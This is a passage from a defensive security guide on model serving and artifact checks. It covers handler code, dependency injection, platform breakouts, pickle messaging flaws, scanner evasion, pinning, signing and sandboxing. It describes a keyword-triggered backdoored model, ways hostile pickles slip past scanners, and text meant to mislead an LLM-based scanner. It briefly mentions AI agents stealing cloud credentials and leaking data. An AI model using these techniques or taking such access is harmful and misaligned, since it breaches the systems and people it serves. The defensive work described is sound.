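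If the harness keeps every program and its output, the team can grade a suspicious result again on a clean machine. The two grades can differ without an attack. One of the 18 disagreements in the SplitBench experiment came from a program whose parts ran in a different order each time, so the same files passed once and failed once.

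## Inference handlers and model servers

A model that does well in tests usually goes onto a server, where other programs send it requests. The code that receives those requests often comes from the same repository as the weights, and it may run for months with access to everything users type.

### From repository to running service

An inference handler is code packaged with a model that a serving platform runs to prepare inputs, call the model and return outputs. On Inference Endpoints, Hugging Face's paid hosting service, the handler is a file called `handler.py`. The one below prints a line each time the platform runs part of it (`load_model` stands for whatever function opens the weights):

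```python
print("hello from the import")

class EndpointHandler:
    def __init__(self, path=""):
        print("hello from start-up")
        self.model = load_model(path)

    def __call__(self, data):
        print("hello from a request")
        return self.model(data["inputs"])
```

According to Hugging Face's *Inference Toolkit*, the platform calls `__init__` when the endpoint starts and `__call__` for every request. Before that, it has to download the bundle and install the packages it lists:

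| What the platform does | When | Where the publisher's code can run |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the repository | At deployment | Nowhere yet |
| Installs the packages in `requirements.txt` | At first start | In a package's installation script |
| Imports `handler.py` | At start | In any statement outside a function |
| Calls `__init__` with the path to the weights | At start | In `__init__`, and in the weights if they are pickle |
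| Calls `__call__` with the user's input | For every request | In `__call__` |

Code in a handler's `__call__` method is the hardest to catch by testing, because it can run only on a particular input. In 2024 researchers at the security company Wiz built a model that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when it received a secret keyword. They planted the code through a pickle file, but a handler could check for the keyword with a single `if` statement.

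Hugging Face uses a valid `handler.py` whichever task the user selects for the endpoint. Someone who selects text classification, expecting to run Hugging Face's own code, may therefore run code written by a stranger. The container type seems to matter too. In *Help with custom handler.py for model inference endpoint*, a forum user reports that their handler had no effect until they changed the type from text generation to "Default". This is only one person's experience, so it is safer to check the repository for `handler.py` than to rely on a menu setting.

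The handler's author may not be the model's publisher. In *Add a custom handler for Inference Endpoints*, a contributor offers a handler and a package list for a model, and Kiwinicki merges them into the repository. A handler can also bring in code from elsewhere. For example, *eri2 / handler.py*, a public handler, starts pip, git and a shell script before its request function. It appears to need software that the platform lacks, and nothing suggests bad intent. But one command copies whatever another person's GitHub repository contains at that moment, so a reviewer who reads only `handler.py` won't see all the code that will run.

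Other model servers, such as TorchServe from the PyTorch project, also run a script from the model's author to load the model, prepare inputs and process outputs.

### Dependency lists

Hugging Face's tutorial handler returns "happy" for any text if the date is a public holiday. It needs a package called `holidays`, which the tutorial adds to `requirements.txt` without a version, so the endpoint installs whichever release is newest at the time. `requirements.txt` can also replace software that the platform supplies. For example, the one in Hugging Face's *Serve any model with Inference Endpoints + Custom Handlers* requires Diffusers 0.31.0 or later.

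A publisher could use the same feature to request an older version of a package. For example, listing a vulnerable release of Transformers and the optional `kernels` package would bring back CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that let a model's configuration run code. Both packages are genuine, so a tool that looks for malicious packages would find nothing. A requirements file can also name a different package index or link directly to a git repository, and pip will then fetch code from there.

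MLflow, which can deploy models as well as store them, had a more direct flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-15379 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how MLflow read dependencies from a model's `python_env.yaml` file and pasted them into a shell command. This happened when the user deployed the model with `env_manager=LOCAL`. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so an entry could contain a second command, as in this outline:

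```python
import subprocess

entry = "numpy; echo hello"                          # from the model's file
subprocess.run(f"pip install {entry}", shell=True)   # installs numpy, prints "hello"
subprocess.run(["pip", "install", entry])            # error: invalid requirement
```

The flaw matters to companies whose servers install only from an internal mirror of approved packages. A hostile package wouldn't be available from the mirror, but an injected command can run without one. On other servers the flaw may add little, because an attacker who can write the dependency list can already name a hostile package.

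NVD lists version 3.8.0 as affected and 3.8.2 as fixed, while OSV's *MLflow Command Injection vulnerability* gives 3.8.1 as the fixed version. Installing 3.8.2 or later provides the fix according to both. GCVE (2026) records a proof of concept, which demonstrates the attack but is not evidence that anyone has used it on a victim.

A review of a bundle should therefore cover its dependency list, including the packages that the listed packages need. The team can pin exact versions, install them once into a container image and use that image on every server. Otherwise, a server that starts next month may run different code from what the team tested.

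### What hostile bundles reached on shared platforms

On a hosted platform, a customer may publish a bundle that runs on the provider's machine. Security researchers have tested how far a hostile customer could get. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes an attack on an unnamed platform. Wiz tested Hugging Face in 2024. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tested Google's Vertex AI that year and reported the results in *ModeLeak*. Hadad (2026) examined Vertex AI again for Unit 42 in *Pickle in the Middle*.

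| Test | Starting access | Boundary crossed | Provider's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praetorian, undated | A trial account that anyone could register | From a customer's container to the provider's internal network | None reported |
| Wiz, 2024 | A Hugging Face account | From one customer's model to the secrets of a shared cluster | Hugging Face resolved the issues and separated the areas where models run |
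| Unit 42, 2024 | A hostile model that someone in the project deploys | From one model to all the others in the project | Google fixed the specific flaws |
| Hadad, 2026 | Any Google Cloud project, and the victim's project ID | From the attacker's project to the victim's model server | Random bucket names and a check of who owns the bucket |

Praetorian's model accepted a web address as one of its inputs, downloaded the text at that address and ran it as code. Scanning the uploaded model could have revealed that it ran downloaded text, but not what that text would do. The testers then found that the container could connect to internal services and databases. Praetorian says an attacker could have stolen data from there. It doesn't name the platform or give a date, so outsiders can't check whether the vulnerability still exists.

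Wiz copied gpt2, put code in its pickle weights and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files at the time but still ran those it had flagged. The code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster and could request the credentials of the machine hosting the container from the cloud's metadata service. The researchers used these credentials to take on the machine's role in the cluster and read secrets stored there. Wiz's post describes access to other customers' models as a possible consequence, while a shorter Wiz summary reports that the researchers gained this access.

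The researchers also tested Spaces, where customers supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container image. Code running in the finished container was well isolated, but code that ran while the platform built the image could reach a registry shared with other customers and read and overwrite their images. A bundle's packages may likewise install on a different machine from the one that serves the model, so the inventory also needs a row for the build.

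Hugging Face wrote in 2024 that it had resolved all the issues related to the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also took credentials from the metadata service, this time through the workers that preview datasets. The earlier fix evidently didn't cover those workers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that the research project that included the earlier Hugging Face attack also covered Replicate and SAP AI Core, which had similar problems.

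#### Two years of the same account on Vertex AI

In the 2024 test, Unit 42's hostile model ran under an account called `custom-online-prediction`. The account had only read permissions, but these were enough to copy every model deployed in the project. It could also copy adapters, the extra weights produced by fine-tuning, which users could not export from Google's console. In a second attack, an attacker with permission to create a training job could access all the project's storage buckets and database tables. The Hacker News (2024) reported both findings that November.

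Hadad's attack started earlier, during the upload. By default, Google's Python library stored a model in a bucket with a name derived from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and the library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it. An outsider could therefore create the bucket first, receive the victim's model and replace it. In the test, the replacement was in place 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Google's service read the file about one second later. The attack worked only if the victim hadn't named a bucket and the default one did not yet exist in that region.

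For these users, anyone who knew the project ID could write the artifact, even though the company had trained the model itself and never downloaded anything from a hub.

When the victim deployed the swapped model, the model's code obtained a token for an account named `custom-online-prediction`, the same name as in 2024. The token again gave access to other deployments' models. Google's fixes, completed in version 1.148.0 of the library in April 2026, protect the upload but don't change what this account can read. Google may have restricted the account separately, though Hadad reports no such change. Customers can reduce the damage by keeping sensitive models in a separate project from anything experimental, as Unit 42 recommended in 2024.

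### Messages between server processes

A large language model may not fit on one GPU, so a model server often divides the work among several processes, sometimes on different machines. The processes exchange requests and partial results as messages. If a process unpickles the messages it receives, anyone who can connect to it can send one that runs code on its machine. Using safetensors weights and a standard handler does not prevent this.

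Many Python servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. It has a convenient function for receiving Python objects, and the function uses pickle:

```python
socket.bind("tcp://*:5555")          # accepts connections on every network interface
message = socket.recv_pyobj()        # unpickles whatever arrives

socket.bind("tcp://127.0.0.1:5555")  # accepts connections from this machine only
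message = socket.recv_json()         # reads plain values
```

In 2024 Oligo Security found the first pattern in Meta's Llama Stack, where it required no login. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other model servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a server for language models, begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

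The Hacker News (2025) traces the whole series to the flaw in Meta's code. Oligo Security gives specific evidence of copying only for SGLang and Max Server. The developers of the other projects may have independently chosen the same convenient function. That would make the problem harder to contain, because tracing copied files would not find every case.

By November 2025 the projects had responded in different ways. DigiconAsia supplies the version numbers and the note on vLLM's old engine:

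| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | Made a new engine the default; the old V0 engine remained vulnerable |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a signature check to messages in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain values |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |

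Sending messages as JSON or msgpack removes the pickle step. A signature check keeps pickle but accepts messages only from processes that hold a secret key, so an attacker who takes over one of those processes can probably still attack the others.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers. This figure is not a count of vulnerable servers, because other software also uses ZeroMQ and an open socket may not unpickle anything.

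#### SGLang in 2026

In February 2026 a researcher at Orca Security reported the same weakness in two more parts of SGLang, one for generating images and other media and one for splitting work between machines. Both are off by default, so an ordinary text server was not exposed. Orca Security counted more than 20 places in the code that call pickle's loading function. The maintainers did not respond before publication in March. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, later listed version 0.5.10 as the fix.

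CERT/CC proposed a patch that tried msgpack first and fell back to pickle if that failed. A hostile pickle message isn't valid msgpack, so the patched code would still load it with pickle. Orca Security considers the fallback acceptable for a transition, but only because the same patch stopped the process from accepting connections from other machines.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the same weakness in another part of SGLang in July. No patch existed on 16 July. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle throughout the code, but the `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` setting still enabled it by default, and CERT/CC advises turning it off. Another CERT/CC note describes an SGLang function that updates a running server's weights and falls back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader. A team that chooses a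 safe loader at startup can therefore still load a pickle file when it later updates the weights.

Teams that run model servers should search both their own code and the installed packages for `recv_pyobj` and `pickle.loads`. On Linux, `ss -ltn` lists the TCP ports on which a machine accepts connections. A port that only the server's own processes use should appear with a local address such as `127.0.0.1`. If those processes run on several machines, they need both a private network and authentication. A login page on the public interface does not protect these ports, because an attacker can connect to them directly.

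### Choosing how to serve a model

A team can use the platform's standard handler with weights only, review a custom handler, or give each model an isolated container of its own:

| Choice | Main cost | Where it fits | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard handler, weights only | No custom processing on the server | Most public models | A `handler.py` or an unexpected package in the running container |
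| Reviewed custom handler | Reading time for each new version | A few models with special needs | Files or package versions that differ from the reviewed ones |
| One isolated container per model | Idle hardware and slower starts | Code from customers or strangers | Access to another model's files, internal services or cloud credentials |

The standard handler should be the default, loading safetensors weights from a copy of the repository that contains no Python files or dependency list. Hugging Face staff, in *Requirements for Hosting LLM via Inference Endpoints*, point to a catalogue of models that need no customisation. Custom processing can often move into the program that calls the model. For example, the application that uses the emotion classifier could check for public holidays itself and wouldn't need a custom handler. The standard handler still depends on the security of the server,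 as SGLang shows, so the server needs regular updates.

A company that serves three or four unusual models can reasonably review each handler. Most handlers are short, but the reviewer also has to check the dependency list and anything the code downloads. The approved files then belong in the company's own repository. A reviewer can miss code that runs only when a particular request arrives, so even a reviewed handler should run under an account that can read only its own model.

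The benchmark company might one day let customers upload models and handlers. It could not review them all, so each would need its own container, account and network rules. This can waste a lot of GPU memory if each model also gets its own GPU. *Kokoro-82M Inference Endpoints handler* suggests an Nvidia L4, which has 24 GB of memory, for a speech model of about 330 MB. The weights of some 70 such models would fit. Platforms can reduce the bill by shutting down idle endpoints, as *OmniShotCut* recommends for its own handler, but the next user then has to wait while the machine starts and loads the model.

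#### Signs of a failure in a running endpoint

An inference endpoint that contacts the cloud metadata service should trigger an alert, because computing an answer doesn't require cloud credentials. Some servers legitimately contact the service at start-up to get credentials for downloading their weights. Supplying the weights another way, or excluding the known start-up request from the alert, reduces false alarms. Orca Security also recommends watching for shells or download tools that the server process starts, and for outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses.

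A team can test its isolation before an attacker does, by putting this code in a harmless handler:

```python
import socket

try:
    socket.create_connection(("169.254.169.254", 80), timeout=2).close()
    print("reachable")
except OSError:
    print("blocked")
```

The address belongs to the metadata service on the large cloud platforms. Being able to reach it doesn't necessarily expose credentials, because some protections let the connection open and withhold only the credentials. The same test should cover a few internal databases and another model's storage. The test is worth running once from `__init__` and once during package installation, since the two may run on different machines with different permissions.

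## Checking an artifact before it is loaded

A team can check an artifact in two ways before loading it. Scanning looks for dangerous content in the file. Pinning and signatures confirm that the file is the one the team meant to get, but not that it is safe. Most published research is about scanners for pickle files, and the results are too poor for anyone to rely on scanning alone.

### Reading a pickle without running it

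Python's `pickletools` module lists the instructions in a pickle file without carrying them out. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub's own scanner uses the module's `genops` function. In this example, `data` is the saved `Greeting` object from earlier, which prints "hello" when a loader opens it:

```python
import pickletools

for instruction, value, position in pickletools.genops(data):
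    print(instruction.name, value)
```

Apart from some bookkeeping, the output is:

```
SHORT_BINUNICODE builtins
SHORT_BINUNICODE print
STACK_GLOBAL None
SHORT_BINUNICODE hello
TUPLE1 None
REDUCE None
STOP None
```

The word "hello" appears only because the file contains it as text, and the `print` function that the file names has not run. A scanner goes through the same instructions, notes each function the file would import and looks it up in a list. `STACK_GLOBAL` takes its names from the stack, so the scanner also has to work out what will be on the stack at that point.

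Hugging Face shows these imports next to each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones. It also runs ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, but says ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks.

### Forbidden and permitted functions

A list of forbidden functions typically includes `eval`, `exec` and the functions that start other programs. Suppose an installed package has a function called `calculate` that passes its argument to `eval`. A pickle file that calls `calculate` can do everything `eval` can, but the scanner won't flag it because `calculate` isn't on the list. A complete list would have to cover every such function in every Python library, including ones not yet published. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls this impossible in practice. The security company therefore switched its scanner, Fickling, to a list of permitted imports.

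Liu and colleagues looked for such functions in Python's built-in libraries and three packages that AI frameworks commonly use. They found 133 that an attacker could misuse, of which 68 could run arbitrary code. Most of the others could read or write files. A language model wrote 108 of the attacks that passed an automatic test, and people confirmed 104 of these, so an attacker can probably replace a blocked function with little effort.

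A list of permitted functions blocks unfamiliar names, but it also rejects harmless models that need a function nobody has added. Some functions cause problems whether they are permitted or forbidden. For example, many YOLO image-recognition models use `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name, to rebuild their network, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. PickleBall reduces this problem by using a separate list for each library, but does not eliminate it.

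PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function on neither. Liu and colleagues doubt that this works, because few users can tell whether an unfamiliar function is dangerous, and people stop reading warnings that are usually false alarms.

### How scanners did in tests

Liu and colleagues tested PickleScan, Hugging Face's version of it, ModelScan and an online service from the security company Protect AI. They put the 133 functions into ordinary pickle files that all four scanners could read. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other three missed all or nearly all. All the files were hostile, so the test did not measure false alarms.

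In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) added hostile code to popular text-generation models from Hugging Face. They made 1,000 models for each of three attacks and compared them with 3,000 unaltered models. One attack calls a little-known package that can run code, and another calls a Python file that comes with the model. In the third, a package replaces part of Python's standard library, so a permitted name leads to the attacker's code.

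In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested scanners, including their new one, also called DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 hostile files. They counted each scanner's errors only among the files it managed to read.

| Tool | *ShadowPickle*: hostile models caught | *ShadowPickle*: harmless models flagged | *DITTO*: files not scanned | *DITTO*: hostile files missed | *DITTO*: harmless files flagged |
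|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 1.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 20.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 2,039 of 3,000 | 54 of 3,000 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
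| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan seems to catch nothing in one study and everything in the other, probably because the studies treat its "unknown" verdict differently. Counting unknown functions as alarms rather than passes lets PickleScan catch new attacks it would otherwise miss, but makes false alarms common instead of rare. Pradhan and colleagues also chose their harmless models from those that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, which favours PickleScan. A team that uses PickleScan has to decide whether to count "unknown" as a pass or an alarm.

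Fickling flagged every hostile model in the first study, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones, so its alarms are weak evidence that a model is hostile. ModelTracer did well, but it loads the model and monitors what happens, so it should run in a sandbox and can't serve as a check before loading.

The abstract of *ShadowPickle* overstates the results in the paper's table when it says that the attacks evade ten scanners. The attacks also require the victim to install a package or download an extra file, and two of them require the victim to turn off PyTorch's restricted mode. The third works with that mode on, but installing the attacker's package could already run hostile code, so the model file adds less danger than it seems.

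Known attacks are much easier to catch. Pradhan and colleagues report that PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 hostile models from an earlier collection. Scanners have an advantage on such a collection because developers can add known attacks to the scanners' lists. Scanning is still worth the fraction of a second it takes because it stops people who reuse old attacks.

#### Looking at how a file uses a function

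DITTO tries to solve the `getattr` problem by looking at what a file does with a function. It lets the normal loader find the pickle data, then intercepts the data before anything runs. It works through the instructions with placeholders instead of real functions and discards the routine steps. It then uses a language model to judge whether the remaining steps look like rebuilding a model. DITTO should pass a file that uses `getattr` to fetch a standard part of a YOLO network, and flag one that gives `eval` code to run.

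DITTO's verdict depends on which language model it uses. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged seven false alarms and missed no hostile files. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised three false alarms but missed 24 hostile files, mostly demonstrations that only print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no errors. A hostile file could also contain text meant to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can keep trying.

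Qin and colleagues assembled the test files themselves, and 92 hostile files is a small sample. Even if it were a random sample of attacks, a scanner that caught all 92 could still miss about 3% of attacks in the long run.

### How hostile files get past a scanner

The simplest way to get past a scanner is to hide malicious code in a file it doesn't read. PyTorch and Joblib can open pickle data inside several kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner that doesn't recognise the format never reaches the pickle instructions. Most of the loading paths that Liu and colleagues found escaped the scanners this way. Most pickle scanners also ignore the Python files and chat templates stored next to the weights.

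A scanner may also read a file differently from the loader. ReversingLabs, a security company, found two hostile models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner, PickleScan, had not marked as unsafe. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that PickleScan checked whether a pickle file was valid before scanning it and skipped invalid files, so it missed hostile code that a loader would still run from a damaged file. Liu and colleagues built nine files that made scanners stop with an error, and seven got past all four scanners. A program that treats a scanner error as a pass would load such files.

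Other hostile files call functions that the scanner doesn't list as dangerous, such as the 133 that Liu and colleagues found. The attack in *ShadowPickle* replaces the standard library on the victim's machine, so the name in the file is harmless on every other machine. A scanner that permits the name and ignores the text passed with it will miss the attack. Fickling caught it, probably because its list of permitted functions is very short. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that scanners also check whether someone has tampered with the Python installation.

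#### What changed after disclosure

Developers fixed some of these problems. Hugging Face quickly removed the two models after ReversingLabs reported them. Protect AI updated its online scanner for some of the nested archives, compressed files and functions that Liu and colleagues reported. More than 40 of Liu and colleagues' reports were still waiting for review when they wrote their paper. Keras closed one loading path in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA closed one in NeMo, its toolkit for building AI models, but postponed closing another for a year because the fix would have made the program unusable.

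Later tests suggest that the fixes covered particular files more than whole classes of attack. In *ShadowPickle*, a newer PickleScan caught only 7 of 57 files based on Liu and colleagues' functions, and a newer ModelScan caught none. In *DITTO*, the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to scan seven archived or compressed files built from the same study. The table doesn't show this failure because PickleScan's 0% miss rate for hostile files excludes at least seven that it couldn't read.

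Pradhan and colleagues had not yet disclosed their attacks when they wrote their paper, and they report no fixes. Before publication, Qin and colleagues disclosed two new ways of hiding a function's name, but they don't say whether anyone has fixed them.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a scanner catches 99% of hostile repositories and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, a seventh of DITTO's false-alarm rate with its default language model. Malspark's count of 5 hostile repositories among 3,273,389 gives these results:

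| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 5 | 3,273,384 |
| Alarms | 5 × 0.99 ≈ 5 | 3,273,384 × 0.001 ≈ 3,273 |

The scanner raises about 3,278 alarms, of which about five are true, or one in 660. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 14 working weeks to check them all. Malspark's five malicious models were GGUF models, which a pickle scanner wouldn't examine, so the assumed 99% detection rate is generous.

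Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in Hugging Face's labels on pickle files in popular repositories from the past year. The hub had marked 21 files as unsafe, but all 21 were harmless, mostly tuned YOLO models.

A second scanner helps only if it makes different mistakes. If another scanner had the same error rates and independent errors, only about eight repositories would trigger both, and five of them would be hostile. In practice, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged the same 21 harmless files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a JFrog scanner designed to raise fewer false alarms, since code in a weights file isn't always malicious.

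Scanning makes more sense where hostile files are more common. If one repository in 100 is hostile, as might be true among new accounts that imitate a well-known publisher, 91% of the same scanner's alarms are correct. Triage should therefore start with who published the file and what the account loading it can access. An alarm on a three-day-old copy of a famous model should be investigated before one on an established publisher's YOLO model.

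Often nobody needs to investigate a flagged model. A nightly benchmark job can skip every flagged model and lose only a few scores. Someone who needs a particular model can look for a safetensors version first and investigate the pickle file only if there is none. A flag alone is not a reason to accuse the publisher.

### Pinning, and account names that change hands

Pinning fixes an artifact to one exact version through its cryptographic hash. A Hugging Face repository is a Git repository, so each saved version has a commit hash that depends on its contents. A program can request that version with the `revision` argument:

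```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "your-org/your-model",
    revision="0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
)
```

The publisher can change what a branch name such as `main` refers to, so a branch name does not work as a pin. A pin also closes timing gaps like the one in Diffusers, but other repositories that the model refers to need their own pins.

Pinning stops an attack that a scanner can easily miss. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. An attacker could then upload a model under the old address, and programs that fetched the model by name would load the attacker's version.

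When an owner moves a model to a new Hugging Face account and then deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users' programs keep working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the model, the redirect ends and the same requests return the attacker's files. Users get no warning of the change. If the owner had deleted the model without moving it, their programs would have stopped working until the attacker replaced it, and they might have noticed.

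Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models containing their own code and gained access to the machines that served them. On Vertex AI, the machine was a container with limited access. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

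If a program requests a pinned commit, the download fails because the attacker's new repository doesn't contain that commit. If the attacker has copied the old history into the new repository, the program gets the genuine files. A scanner doesn't detect the change of owner. It might detect malicious code in the replacement, but it would pass poisoned weights in a safetensors file.

OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* relays advice to pin models to specific commits and keep copies in trusted storage. A copy also protects against downtime if the publisher deletes its account. Pinning does not make a bad version safe, and it also blocks the publisher's corrections.

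### What a signature proves

A hash shows that two files are identical, but somebody still has to supply the right hash. The publisher can digitally sign the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the team knows that the key belongs to the publisher, it knows who published the file, but not whether the file is harmless.

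An attacker can sign a hostile model with their own key, so checking only that a file has a signature is useless. The team has to decide in advance whose key it expects. Even then, someone who steals the publisher's key can produce valid signatures, and so can an insider, like the intern at ByteDance, if the company automatically signs whatever its training jobs produce.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits but doesn't require it, so a model may have no signature to verify. Its documentation says that a signed commit guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

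In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing whole models. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any weights format and can be copied with the model to a mirror or a storage bucket. NVIDIA was an early user and signs models in its catalogue. The verifier should also reject files that aren't on the signed list, because otherwise an attacker could add a Python file without invalidating the signature.

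Signing is also useful inside a company. In Hadad's attack on Vertex AI, an outsider replaced a customer's model between upload and deployment. If the customer had signed the model after training and the server had checked the signature before loading, the server would have rejected the replacement.

#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. For a model, it should give the hash of each file, the base model, the datasets, any custom code and the versions of the libraries that load the model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can also describe models and datasets.

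The list is useful when someone announces a problem with a component. After the disclosure of the Transformers flaw CVE-2026-4372, a company with complete lists could have searched them for systems with both a vulnerable version of Transformers and the `kernels` package, instead of inspecting each machine. The list doesn't prove that a component is safe, and it is only as accurate as the program or person that wrote it.

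### An order of checks

The cheap checks should come first, because they often make the expensive ones unnecessary:

1. Confirm the publisher. Follow a link from the publisher's own website, and check whether the address redirects to another account. Stop if you can't establish who owns the repository.
2. Choose one commit and download it without loading anything. Compare the hashes or the signature with what the publisher has announced elsewhere. Stop if they don't match. If there is nothing to compare, record the hashes, which at least reveal later changes.
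3. List the files and keep only those you need. Stop if the model requires custom code or a pickle file and the team hasn't agreed to accept one.
4. Scan what remains, and read which files the scanner examined. Stop if it reports an alarm, an error or a file that it couldn't read.
5. If the team still needs a flagged file, have someone list its instructions with `pickletools` and explain every import. Stop if any import remains unexplained.
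6. Copy the approved files to the team's own storage, add their hashes to the bill of materials and load only from there. Stop if the hash differs at load time.

Step 4 often goes wrong without anyone noticing. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found in popular repositories, 685 had no valid scan result, and the most popular of these had 2.6 million downloads a month. They found nothing malicious in the 685, but a program that only looks for bad labels would have passed a hostile file among them:

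```python
if label == "unsafe":    # lets unscanned files through
    refuse()

if label != "safe":      # refuses unscanned files too
    refuse()
```

The stricter version would refuse 39% of the 9,544 files, because Hugging Face had labelled only 5,840 of them safe. It had labelled another 2,998 "caution".

A missing warning can also mean that the file was never scanned. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded hostile samples to four hosting sites. OpenCSG's scanner never examined them, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models. Hugging Face had five scanners, but none flagged the attack that replaces part of Python's standard library.

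A team can test its scanner by saving the `Greeting` object in every format it accepts, including compressed files and archives, and scanning the results. The scan report should list each file and its call to `print`. If it marks a file clean without listing any imports, the scanner probably did not read the pickle inside.

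## Limiting what a hostile artifact can do

Sooner or later a hostile artifact will pass every check. A team can limit the damage in advance by controlling which account loads the file and what that account can reach.

### Six limits, in the order to build them

The loading process should run under its own account, which holds no keys. *Security Model*, part of the documentation for Google's gVisor sandbox, points out that an attacker needn't break out of a container if a vulnerable service or another interface is within reach. Code that finds a hub token can log in to the hub, however strong the container is. The nightly benchmark job would then have to download, grade and publish in processes separate from the one that loads the artifact. This takes some programming but removes most of what an attacker would want.

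An account without keys can still get them from the cloud's metadata service, so the team has to block that service's address in the network, using a firewall rule that takes minutes to write. A check in the loader is not enough, because other code can bypass it. According to Elastic, a security company, Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses stopped the July intruder's early attempts to reach the service through the dataset loader. But the list covered only the loader's own requests, and code that later ran on the workers could contact the service directly.

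The loading process usually needs no outgoing connections if a separate downloader fetches the files without opening them. Only the downloader then needs a list of permitted hosts. Such a list can't block every leak, since the ARTEX agent sent stolen data out through Hugging Face, which the list would normally include. Code can also leak a key by putting it in a host name that it looks up, so the loading process should have no access to DNS, the service that turns names into addresses.

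A program that loads a model usually needs to read only that model and write to one folder. Its parsers have only the program's permissions, so restricting the program's file access restricts every parser, including those nobody has examined. This restriction doesn't hide the program's own environment variables, which is another reason to keep keys out of them.

Docker, the most common container program, can apply most of these limits in one command:

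```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 10001 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --pids-limit 256 --memory 32g \
  -v /staging/model-17:/model:ro -v /results/model-17:/out \
  loader-image python run.py
```

The program has no network access, runs as an ordinary user and can write only to `/tmp` and `/out`. Docker doesn't copy the host's environment variables into the container unless someone configures it to.

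The downloader and the publisher may still need credentials, which should expire quickly, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends. A token that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log a week later. Short expiry protects less against code that runs while the token is valid, because a theft like the one on Sysdig's marimo decoys takes only minutes.

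Using a disposable machine for each job takes the most effort. It removes any packages, altered libraries and background programs that hostile code leaves behind, as long as the next machine starts from the original image and shares no writable cache with the last. If a cloud machine takes two minutes to start and the company tests 300 models a night, each on its own machine, it pays for ten extra machine-hours a night. Lighter kinds of isolation start in about a second.

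### Four kinds of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls files, memory and devices. Programs make requests to it through system calls. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take control of the whole machine, so limiting how much of the host's kernel an isolated program can use reduces the risk.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Main cost | With a GPU |
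|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files and devices that the rules allow | Writing and maintaining the rules | The program can use the host's GPU driver |
| Container | The kernel | Little | As above, and setup tools run as root on the host |
| Container with its own kernel layer, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Slower system calls and file access | The layer forwards GPU calls to the host's driver |
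| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, which runs the machine, and virtual devices | Start-up time and memory | The machine can take over a whole card; some light versions support none |

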